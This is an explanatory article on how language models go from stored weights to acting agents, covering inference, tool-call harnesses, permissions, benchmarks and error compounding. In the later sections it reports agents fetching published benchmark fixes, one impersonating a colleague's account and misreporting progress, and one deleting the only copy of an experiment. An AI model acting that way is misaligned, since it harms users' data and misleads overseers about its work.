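# Trained AI models as autonomous agents: how a stored model comes to act

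## What a stored model is, and what copying and querying do

A large language model is software that continues text. Given the opening of a sentence, a question or a page of computer code, it computes what is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produce these models by training, a long automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions are good. The result is a file containing those numbers. Most people know the models through chatbots. Since 2025 companies have also run them as AI agents, which are running systems that choose actions, observe the effects and choose again in pursuit of a goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent as an AI that can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment, for instance by creating files or acting on the web, "with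 little to no human oversight".

A running agent and a file that nobody has opened for a year can contain exactly the same numbers, so the numbers alone cannot explain the difference between them. Explaining it also requires knowing what the numbers are for.

### Weights, tokens and context

Engineers call the numbers weights, or parameters. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's reproduction of California's law on the most powerful AI models, defines a model weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. A stored model consists of its weights, with nothing running.

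The inputs and outputs are tokens, short chunks of text that average about four characters, or three quarters of a word, in English. GPT-3 has a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its inputs and outputs are sequences of tokens from that list. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) explains step by step how GPT-3 works before asking whether such a system is an agent. Its running example is the phrase "Elephants don't play", which splits into the five tokens "Ele", "phants", "don", "'t" and "play".

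The context is all the text and other input available to the model when it produces its next output. It includes the user's question, the earlier conversation, any documents the surrounding software has added, and the part of the answer the model has already written. GPT-3 could take 2,048 tokens of context, or about 1,500 words, and newer models can take far more.

With these terms one can state what a language model computes:

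$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{context})$$

A language model calculates the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next, given the context. In GPT-3, the calculation starts with a table of weights that turns every token into a list of 12,288 numbers. The table has about 618 million weights (50,257 tokens times 12,288 numbers each). Because word order matters, the software adds a signal for each token's position. The lists then go through 96 blocks of arithmetic. In each block, an operation called attention combines information from different tokens, so the calculation for a verb can use a subject many words back. A neural network then transforms the result. After the last block, a final multiplication produces one score for every token in the vocabulary.

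Scores are not yet probabilities. A formula called softmax converts them:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called temperature. Suppose that only three tokens have scores worth considering after "Elephants don't play", and that these invented scores are 5 for "chess", 3 for "video" and 1 for a full stop. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so unlikely tokens are chosen more often. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the draw to a roulette wheel with segments of unequal size.

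One draw gives one token. To get a text, the software adds the token to the end of the context and runs the whole calculation again, and it keeps doing so until the draw lands on a special token that marks the end, or until the text reaches a set maximum length. The probability of a complete answer is therefore a product, which *PrefillShare* (2026), a paper on the engineering of such systems, writes as

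$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t}; \theta)$$

where $X$ is the prompt (the input text), $Y$ is the answer, $T$ is now the number of tokens in it, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens that already exist at step $t$, and $\theta$ is the weights. In the elephant example, if "games" follows "video" with probability 0.95 and a full stop follows "games" with probability 0.9, the ending "video games." has a probability of 0.117 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about one in ten. Only the text grows from step to step. The weights $\theta$ are the same at every step.

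Engineers call this use of a finished model inference. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that GPT-3 needs about 350 trillion arithmetic operations to summarize a 1,750-token essay in 250 tokens, and that a person doing them by hand, 40 hours a week, would need around 500 million years. Somebody has to load the weights from disk into the memory of suitable processors and start the program that does the arithmetic, because a stored file performs no operations itself.

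### Copying

To copy a model is to duplicate its weights file. Take a model with 100 billion parameters. In the common number format FP16 each one occupies 2 bytes, as *Stream2LLM* (2026) notes in its own memory calculations, so the file has a size of

100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 billion bytes = 200 GB.

Transferring the file over a 1 GB-per-second connection takes 200 seconds, while training the model may have taken months.

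The copy has the same 1.6 trillion bits as the original, which ordinary software can confirm by computing a short fingerprint, called a checksum, from each file and comparing the two. Given the same context, the original and the copy produce the same probabilities, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines.

Copying a stored model duplicates the file without running the model. Even a million copies produce no text while they sit in storage. Copying uses storage and bandwidth, while inference uses processors and fast memory. A 200 GB model needs far more fast memory than an ordinary home computer has, so a person can easily own a copy that they have no means to run.

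While a model produces an answer, the machine keeps intermediate results for all the tokens so far in a temporary store, the key-value cache, to avoid computing them again. The cache is not part of the weights file, so someone who copied that file halfway through an answer would get no trace of the answer in progress. *Stream2LLM* calculates that for Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, the cache takes about 4 GB for a single request with a context of 32,000 tokens, compared with 16 GB for the model's weights at the same precision.

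Copying still matters because whoever has the weights can run them without asking the developer. They can also modify and adapt them, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out in its discussion of publicly released models. Californian law reflects this by requiring large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights against theft. But its list of "critical safety incidents", in the text that AGORA reproduces, includes the theft of weights only where death or bodily injury results. A stolen file that stays on a disk does not meet that definition, because the harm has to come from something that people or machines do afterwards.

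### One query, from request to answer

A query is one request to a running model. The model returns an output, and the query ends. Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models gives a nearly minimal example. A program sends the text "Hello, Claude", along with the model's name and a limit of 1,024 tokens for the answer. The model replies "Hello!".

*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) divides the handling of a request into phases. The request first waits until the provider's scheduling software assigns it to a machine, which normally has the weights loaded already. During the next phase, called prefill, the machine processes the entire input in one pass and produces the first output token. During decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, feeding each new token back in as input for the next. *Breaking the Boundaries of Long-Context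 LLM Inference* (2025) explains that in a standard model every one of these steps uses all the weights. Some newer models use only part of their weights for each token. When the model produces the end token, the machine stops and the service sends back the text.

Anthropic's example lists 12 input tokens and 6 output tokens for this exchange, and notes that the answer ended normally. The two words need fewer than 12 tokens, so the service presumably adds markers to show where the user's message begins and ends. No computation runs after the answer is finished, so the model does not wait for a response or think about the greeting.

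The weights are the same afterwards as before. Inference reads them and writes nothing back. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, sets out the contrast with training. Inference consists of a forward pass, from input to output. Training adds a backward pass, which measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights to reduce it. A query involves only the forward pass, so the checksum of the file would be identical after a billion queries. Van Duijn and colleagues accordingly treat the model as a function without memory,

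$$f(p) \rightarrow a$$

with a prompt $p$ going in and an answer $a$ coming out. The notation hides the random draw, and the same prompt can give different answers on different occasions. But the variation comes from the draw. The earlier calls have left nothing behind in the weights that could cause it.

A chatbot's second answer takes account of the first because the surrounding software sends the earlier text again. Anthropic's service is stateless by default, which means that it keeps nothing of the conversation between requests, so a program has to send the full history each time to continue. A conversation of ten exchanges is therefore ten separate queries, each with a longer context than the last. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest testing this by asking a chatbot to think of a number and keep it secret. Unless the number appears in the text that the software sends with the next query,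 there is no secret number, and the chatbot generates one only when asked to reveal it.

A query uses some electricity and returns a string of text. Any further effect depends on who or what receives the string. Suppose a model produces a one-line command to delete a folder of old invoices. If a user reads the command in a chat window and closes it, the folder is still there. If the user pastes the command into a terminal, the folder is deleted, and most people would say that the user deleted it. If a program executes the command without showing it to anyone, the folder is also deleted, but no person made a decision about it at that moment. The weights, the context and the tokens can be identical in all three cases.

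Text can be harmful even when a human has to act on it. The Californian law lists "expert-level assistance" with a biological or chemical weapon among its catastrophic risks, and such assistance can consist entirely of words that somebody reads and follows. The law has a separate entry for a model that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime itself, without meaningful human oversight. That entry can apply only if the model's output goes to a machine that acts on it, usually a harness, the software that carries out the model's commands and sends the results back to it.

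### A book, a program and a model

The stored model is inert, and in that respect it resembles a book. A printer can make a million copies of a book on locksmithing without opening a lock, because the text has effects only through its readers. Barandiaran and Almendros come close to this comparison when they deny that language models are autonomous agents and call such a model a "library-that-talks".

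The comparison with a book works for a file at rest but begins to fail with the first query. A book contains all its sentences before anyone reads it, whereas the sentences in a model's answer may never have existed before, and the file contains no list of them. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves stress that a model does not simply store statistics about its training text, and they describe it as a compressed engine that transforms its input. A book also depends on its reader for all the activity it gives rise to, but with a model, inference supplies some of that activity.

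A stored model more closely resembles an ordinary computer program. *The Abstraction*, a chapter in Remzi and Andrea Arpaci-Dusseau's textbook on operating systems, calls a program "a lifeless thing" that "just sits there on the disk". This is true of a mail program, a web browser and the software that controls a factory robot. To start a program, the operating system reads its code from the disk into memory, sets aside working space, opens channels for input and output, and directs the processor to the first instruction. The running program is called a process. *Processes*, a set of University of Washington course notes, explains that several processes can run copies of the same program at once, each independent of the others.

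A stored model is only a file, and a file cannot do anything. People often conclude from this that a model cannot act, but the same reasoning would prove that a mail program cannot send mail. The premises are true of the file on disk, but the conclusion matters only if it is about the running model.

A weights file is not a program. It contains only numbers, with no instructions for opening a file or sending a message, and a separate inference program has to do the arithmetic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is therefore imprecise when it defines an AI model as "a computer program". A defender of the argument can point this out, but it does not save the conclusion. Plenty of everyday software consists of scripts, text files that another program, an interpreter, has to read and carry out, and scripts still have effects. Much the same inference program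 can also serve many different models, so differences between their outputs come mostly from the weights.

*The Abstraction* recommends describing a process by listing the memory, processor registers and open files it can read and change. This method also works well for models. On UNIX systems, a new process starts with three open channels, one for input, one for output and one for error messages. A process that never obtains more than these can print text and do little else, and a model behind a plain chat window is in roughly the same position. If the process gets access to a mailbox, a bank account or a company's servers, it can affect more, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

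People write books and ordinary programs, but no one wrote a model's weights. A programmer can read a mail program's instructions and list the circumstances in which it will send a message, but Barandiaran and Almendros concede that the steps of a model's calculation do not divide into functions that a human would recognize. A mail program and a model with the same mailbox open may therefore have the same inventory, though only with the mail program can someone predict what it will send by reading the file.

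Barandiaran and Almendros grant that tools give a model something like a body and an environment, but they don't think these connections are enough to make it an autonomous agent. On their account, an autonomous agent must also maintain itself and generate its own goals, which no language model does. That may be right, and it is compatible with everything said so far, because a process can delete a folder whether or not the goal was its own.

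### From text predictors to agents

The connections came gradually, over about six years.

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3. It was trained on about 300 billion tokens of text, and it only continued whatever text it received. Users found that they could get translations or summaries by describing the task in the prompt, sometimes with a few examples. The output was text for a person to read or a programmer to process.

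In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat interface to a related model. Further training on human judgements of its answers had made the model much better at following requests. It still computed the probability of the next token, and its answers still went to a screen.

Tool use spread in 2023. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, programmers published a series of projects between March and June, such as AutoGPT, SuperAGI and MiniAGI, which fed a model's output back to it as input and connected it to web browsers, search engines and programming consoles. These early systems often went wrong. Mistakes accumulate when a model runs unattended, because no one is there to notice and correct them as a person does in a chat. If each step independently has a 98 per cent chance of success, a sequence of fifty steps has only about a 36 per cent chance of finishing without an error.

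In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and services. Before then, developers mostly had to build each connection separately. Other companies quickly adopted the standard.

By 2025 agents were being sold as products, including ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched that year. *State of AI* (2026) examines 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. It describes a shift from single requests for text towards multi-step work with tools. It also finds that models trained to reason at length before answering have handled a steadily rising share of all tokens since early 2025. The study covers one service, whose customers may not resemble the average chatbot user, so it is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

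In 2026 developers made agent work a main selling point of new models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, from July, which needed far fewer tokens for agent tasks than its predecessors, and Claude Opus 5.5, from September, which had better results in agent work and coding. It puts the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, about three to six months behind on the most demanding agent tests. With that gap, if a company offers a model in spring as a service on its own machines, by autumn anyone can copy the file of a similarly capable model in a few minutes and connect it to whatever they like.

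## How a loop of tool calls turns output into action

The harness that makes this connection is ordinary software that people wrote line by line. It carries out the model's commands, returns the results and queries the model again, in a loop. Van Duijn and colleagues compare it to a horse's harness, which directs the animal's strength towards useful work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, count a system as an AI agent only if it has such a loop. They reserve "harness" for the software that runs the loop, and call the tools and memory around it a scaffold. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, use "harness" for everything around the model. The wider usage is more useful, since none of these parts are in the weights file.

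### One pass through the loop

Bolin (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. In his example, a user asks in seven words for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness first assembles the context, which starts with general instructions, a list of tools with the arguments each one accepts, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for permission, and the name of the current folder. The user's request comes after these. Liu and Han measured such instructions and tool descriptions at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, 7,000 in its competitor OpenCode, and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line.

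The harness then sends the context to the model as an ordinary query. The model can answer with text for the user or with a tool call, which is a piece of text in a format that the harness can read. In Bolin's example it looks roughly like this:

```
{"name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": "cat README.md"}}
```

The command `cat README.md` displays the contents of a file. The model generates this line one token at a time, using the same arithmetic as for any other text. Further training has made it likely to produce such lines when a tool would help. Before the command can run, the harness has to parse the line by splitting it into a tool name and arguments and checking that both are valid.

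The harness then checks whether the call is permitted. Developers who use Anthropic's harness can let some tools run automatically, block others and have a person approve the rest. If the rules block a call, the harness doesn't run it and adds a rejection message to the context where the result would have gone. The model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue. If the rules allow the call, the harness executes it, in this case by starting a process on the user's computer, then appends the output to the context and queries the model again.

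The cycle ends when the model produces an answer with no tool call in it. That is a rule in the harness's code. The model has no switch for ending a run, and only makes an answer without a tool call more or less probable. Developers can also set limits on the number of passes and on spending. Anthropic's harness compares spending with the limit after each answer arrives, so a run can overshoot by the cost of an answer. The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

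```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + user's request
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    context = context + output
    if output contains no tool call:
        stop
    for each tool call in output:
        if the permission rules allow it:
            result = execute(tool call)   # the environment can change here
        else:
            result = "permission denied"
        context = context + result
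    if passes or spending exceed the limit:
        stop
```

GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the Copilot command-line agent, describes the same cycle, with exactly one model call per pass. A run of a hundred passes is therefore a hundred queries, each with the full history, as in a chat. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Alibaba's model Qwen3.7-Max in mini-SWE-agent to write entire programs. An average run took 104 steps, over which the model received 3.98 million tokens and produced 47,000.

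As Bolin concedes, the total amount of text sent grows with the square of the number of steps. Providers avoid most of the repeated computation by reusing intermediate results for the unchanged beginning of the context. When the context nears the model's maximum length, the harness replaces older parts with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a run may be lost when this happens.

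### The loop in formulas

The same cycle takes three lines of notation:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

$$(s_{t+1},\, o_{t+1}) = E(s_t, a_t)$$

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + a_t + o_{t+1}$$

Here $h_t$ is the history at step $t$, meaning everything in the context so far. The policy $\pi_\theta$, with fixed weights $\theta$, gives the probability of each possible action given that history, and the sign $\sim$ means that the software draws one action at random according to those probabilities. An action is a string of tokens, so its probability is the product of its token probabilities, as with any answer. The state $s_t$ is the actual environment, including all its files, accounts and machines. $E$ describes how the environment responds, including whatever other people and programs do in the meantime. It yields a new state and an observation $o_{t+1}$, the result that the harness reports. The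 plus signs in the last line mean appending text.

In an agent's run, the environment supplies the next entry in the history, whereas in a chat a person writes it. That entry depends on the environment's state, which the model's own action may have changed. A run can therefore correct itself or go wrong without human input. It can go wrong because the history $h$ may not match the state $s$. For example, the history may contain the line "message sent to Alex" when the message went to someone else.

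### A bug fix in nine steps

Anthropic's documentation illustrates the loop with a request to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`, a file that handles logins. The run below is an invented, longer version that adds a mistaken step and a refused command. Each login token stores its expiry time in seconds, but `Date.now()` returns the current time in milliseconds. The program therefore treats every login as expired, because the number on the right of the comparison `token.exp < Date.now()` is about a thousand times too large.

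| Step | Text the model emits (simplified) | What the harness does | What it adds to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `shell: npm test` | Runs the project's tests | 3 of 12 tests fail, because valid logins count as expired |
| 2 | `read: auth.ts` | Reads the file | The code, including `token.exp < Date.now()` |
| 3 | `read: auth.test.ts` | Reads the file | The tests, which give expiry times in seconds |
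| 4 | `edit: auth.ts`, new line `token.exp < Date.now() * 1000` | Writes the new line to the disk | "File changed" |
| 5 | `shell: npm test` | Runs the tests | The same 3 tests fail |
| 6 | `edit: auth.ts`, new line `token.exp * 1000 < Date.now()` | Writes the new line to the disk | "File changed" |
| 7 | `shell: npm test` | Runs the tests | All 12 tests pass |
| 8 | `shell: git push` (publish the code to the team) | Finds that its rules require approval, and runs nothing | "Permission denied" |
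| 9 | "I fixed the expiry check. All 12 tests pass. I could not publish the change." | Finds no tool call and stops | Nothing |

The first lasting change happens at step 4. `auth.ts` changes when the harness asks the operating system to write the new line, not when the model finishes emitting the tool call. If the harness crashed between those two moments, the file would stay as it was. At step 8 the model emits the same kind of text, but it never leads to a change. Steps 2 and 3 only read. Anthropic's harness can run read-only calls at the same time, but it runs calls that modify something one after another.

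The edit at step 4 multiplies the wrong side of the comparison and makes the mismatch worse. At step 6 the same weights produce the right edit because the context now contains the failed test from step 5, which resulted from the earlier edit. If the first edit had been right, the tests at step 5 would have passed and the run would have been two steps shorter.

### What the weights, harness, permissions and environment contribute

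The weights determine which text comes out at each step. If they were replaced with random numbers, the output would be gibberish, the harness would find no tool call in it, and the run would end after one pass. Without the harness, `npm test` would be text that never ran. With a looser permission rule, the two-word command at step 8 would have sent the code to everyone on the project. And if the environment had contained no tests, the mistaken edit at step 4 could easily have been the last, followed by a report of success.

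Liu and Han discovered the environment's influence by accident while testing models on bugs from public software projects. In early runs the agents had web access, and in 71 per cent of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the published fix from GitHub. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off web access, which removed an action the agents could take without changing the models' weights.

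Permissions often have gaps because each tool accesses the environment separately. According to Bolin, Codex restricts folder and network access only for its built-in shell tool. Tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol must enforce their own limits.

A harness can even supply the final answer. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one model directs several specialised agents. In 26 of those runs, the model provider's content filter cut off the directing model, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Someone reading only that answer would wrongly attribute it to the model.

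### From ReAct to current harnesses

The design dates from October 2022, when researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct. They gave a model a few examples in which short written reasoning alternated with actions such as a Wikipedia search, and software pasted each result back into the context. *From Language to Action* (Chowa, Alvi and colleagues, 2025) names ReAct alongside Toolformer and Reflexion in describing how models came to operate in decision loops. Toolformer, which Meta published in February 2023, was trained to insert calls to a calculator or a search engine in the middle of its own sentences. Reflexion had the model critique a failed attempt and added the critique to the context of the next one. AutoGPT, part of a wave of projects in spring 2023, had GPT-4 generate its own subtasks in an open-ended loop.

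These systems are now obsolete, mostly because current models have had far more training in long sequences of tool calls. The ReAct cycle survives as a baseline. In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, still used a simple harness called ReAct and asked whether far more elaborate commercial harnesses were any better.

### The same model in different harnesses

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) holds the model fixed and compares harnesses by time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's ReAct harness in 50.7 per cent of resamplings of the results. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's Triframe harness in 14.5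 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. The commercial harnesses may have shown no clear advantage partly because people mostly use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, although no user was present.

Other comparisons found large gaps between harnesses. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long workflows across several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3 per cent in Claude Code and 69.8 per cent in Codex, while GLM-5.1's score varied by less than one point. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that range from 23.2 to 38.8 per cent depending on the harness.

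Many such figures come from a single run of each combination. But the software draws tokens at random, so an agent that fixes a bug in one run may fail to fix it in the next. Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in three harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. Their main test was SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in public software. On its 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks at the median, as did switching the harness, while switching the model changed 26 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

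The best-documented exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on a larger set of 445 tasks. This happened because some of its answers hit the length limit for a single response. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, so 34 attempts ended there and 33 of them failed. Another exception was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. Costs varied more than scores did. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much to run in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in solved tasks.

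Liu and Han also cite another team's finding that one harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4 per cent with a complete one. A badly connected harness can waste most of a model's ability. Among well-built harnesses, the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of harness, at least for fixing bugs.

The harness matters more when it controls whether the model receives something it needs. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tests whether models follow a bank's conduct rules. Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6 per cent of cases correctly in a harness with an added reviewer, but 82.1 per cent in one where it could reach the rules only through a search tool. A rule that never enters the context cannot affect the output unless the model learned it in training. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, did about equally well in every harness.

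Length and openness of the task matter too. Hu and colleagues found that on bug repair, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. On ProgramBench, where the agent has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one, the strongest models gained from a richer harness. The researchers then added parts to mini-SWE-agent separately and measured the change in score, in percentage points:

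| Part added | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Subagents for specific jobs | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Summaries in place of long histories | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All parts together, including planning and stored instructions | +7.37 | +6.21 |

The results for both models point in the same direction in every row, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Summaries cut the tokens the models received by more than half, and apparently left out some requirements. The gains came partly from better-targeted exploration. In one task, mini-SWE-agent ran the original program 133 times to see how it behaved and passed 25 per cent of the tests, while the full harness ran it 43 times and passed 68 per cent.

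### Handing work to subagents

A subagent is a second run that the main run starts. The main model emits a tool call that describes a task, such as finding every place where a program checks a login token. The harness opens a fresh context containing that description, runs the loop on it, often with the same weights, and returns the final answer to the main run as the result of the call. In Anthropic's harness, only this final answer enters the main context, so fifty steps of searching can add only a paragraph to it.

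Hu and colleagues gave their subagents a restricted set of tools and did not let them start subagents of their own. The subagents worked in the same folder as the main agent, so their edits stayed on the disk, but the record of how they made those edits never reached the main context. If a subagent deletes a file and leaves this out of its report, the main model has no sign of the deletion until something breaks.

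Delegation helped when the jobs were narrow, such as comparing the new program's output with the original's. When Hu and colleagues instead gave subagents general roles, such as architecture design and code generation, scores fell below the plain harness's, even though DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed 52 per cent more input tokens. They suspect that coordination used up effort and that the subagents' output did not quite fit the task.

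Subagents can also help choose an action. In Triframe, as METR describes it, one subagent gives advice before every step, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals. The harness executes only the highest-rated one, so most of the tool calls the model writes never run.

### Acting through a screen

Many programs offer no commands that a harness could call, so computer-use agents operate them through the screen, as a person would. The harness takes a screenshot and adds it to the context. The model, which must be able to process images, then emits a tool call, such as a click at certain coordinates or some text to type. The harness passes this to the operating system as a mouse or keyboard event and takes another screenshot. The formulas stay the same, with a picture as the observation. But the effect of an action now depends heavily on what is on the screen, so a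 click at the same coordinates can open a menu in one case and confirm a payment in another.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent looking up a flight on Delta Air Lines' website. At step 3 it selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA", the code for Seattle's airport, there. It recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened Delta's site at step 8, having lost about five steps to one misplaced click.

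Across 1,259 recorded runs, Duan and colleagues counted 1,403 errors, and the agents repaired 725 of them without help. Agents using desktop software through screenshots repaired 55 per cent of their errors, while a web agent repaired 33 per cent. These groups used different models and tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to the interface alone.

Typing into the wrong box leaves visible evidence, but bad decisions about how to approach a task often do not. For example, a spreadsheet with the wrong month's figures looks as tidy as one with the right figures. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) finds that, in long tasks involving several applications, these bad decisions trigger no error message and stay hidden for a median of 17 steps. In 60 per cent of cases, they surface only at the final step.

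### How errors compound

The earlier figure for fifty steps at 98 per cent each comes from a formula for $n$ independent steps, where each succeeds with probability $p$ and one unrepaired error ruins the task:

$$P = p^n$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $n = 100$ this gives 0.366, or about 37 per cent. The chance falls below one half at step 69. If the agent catches and repairs a share $r$ of its errors, the formula becomes

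$$P = \bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

and with $r = 0.9$ the result is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90 per cent. Repairing nine errors in ten is worth as much as making a tenth as many. At the repair rates that Duan and colleagues measured, the same agent would finish 64 per cent of the time (with 55 per cent of errors repaired) or 51 per cent (with 33 per cent repaired).

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a similar model fitted agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks well. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. Each agent therefore has a half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour should succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks. Ord leaves open whether this holds for other kinds of work.

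The assumption of independence is wrong at the level of single steps, where an error is more likely after another error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs, with steps labelled correct or incorrect. In software engineering, 3.0 per cent of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4 per cent of those that followed a wrong step. For tasks in a command-line terminal, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent. One would expect this from the loop, since a mistaken action stays in the history and may also have damaged the environment, and both affect the next step.

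If the chance of an error depended only on whether the previous step was wrong, the software-engineering rates would make about 4.8 per cent of all steps wrong in the long run. Independent errors at that rate would leave 25 per cent of runs of 28 steps, the average length in this group, free of mistakes. Clustered errors would leave about 43 per cent free of mistakes. The simple formula, which treats errors as independent, therefore underestimates both the chance of a run with no mistakes and the chance of further mistakes after the first.

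Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends largely on the feedback it gets from its environment. The software-engineering agents in Rahman and colleagues' study overlooked their mistakes in 76 per cent of cases, yet solved the task 72 per cent of the time, because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. In terminal tasks, the agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19 per cent. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) similarly reports that repairs succeed when the harness returns a usable signal, but that agents often miss real errors when they do final checks against criteria they made up. A repair rate of nine in ten is therefore plausible for code with good tests but optimistic for most office work.

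A signal also has to change what the agent does. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 per cent of them, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those, no agent acted on it. In one example, set in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", then sent the question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Each report went back into the context and made another more likely.

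Success rates don't measure the damage an agent does while completing a task. Rahman and colleagues describe one run in which an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent then finished its task, and the test scored the run as solved.

Repair is hardest when an action has already affected a system outside the machine. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough to repair 35 of their 95 failed runs. In many of the others, the fault was in a plan that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring can also cause harm. If the harness goes back to a context from before a payment, the model may emit the payment call a second time, and the bank will carry out both payments.

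## How models are trained to act

For a harness to run useful commands, the model must produce them in the right format and at the right time. Whether it does depends on its weights, which companies set in stages. They first pretrain the model on text, then usually train it to imitate examples. After that, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts the weights based on the results.

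### What text supplies and what it leaves out

Pretraining adjusts the weights to improve prediction. The software takes a passage of training text, computes the model's probability for each next token, and changes the weights to reduce the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual next token in the passage, and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss is low when the model gives the actual tokens high probabilities. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI pretrained that model on 15.5 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from its competitor DeepSeek, reports 45 trillion, including images.

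Text on this scale describes many actions and their results. Programmers post commands along with the error messages that followed, and code archives record changes with the bugs they fixed. A model that predicts such text well has to give "Permission denied" a high probability after a command that the user had no right to run. Pretraining therefore supplies much of what an agent needs to know, which is why ReAct could produce a working agent in 2022 from a few examples in the prompt.

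The training text doesn't show the consequences of the model's own choices. Suppose a passage is a log in which a programmer typed `git pull`, and the model gave `git push` a probability of 80 per cent. The software shifts some probability towards `git pull` and moves on to the next token, with `git pull` in the context. Nobody runs `git push`, so its effects never enter the training. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) argues that all models trained purely on text are limited in this way. Their outputs during training do not affect their later inputs, so they cannot learn to exploit such effects.

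Logs by competent people also contain few of the mistakes that models make. After a model makes a bad edit, the history in its context is unlike most of its training text, which may partly explain why one error so often follows another.

Some developers now include agent material in pretraining. DeepSeek's pretraining data for V4.1-Flash included recordings of computer use, though a recording shows only the results of someone else's choices. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that turns Wikipedia and web pages into interactive environments for continued pretraining.

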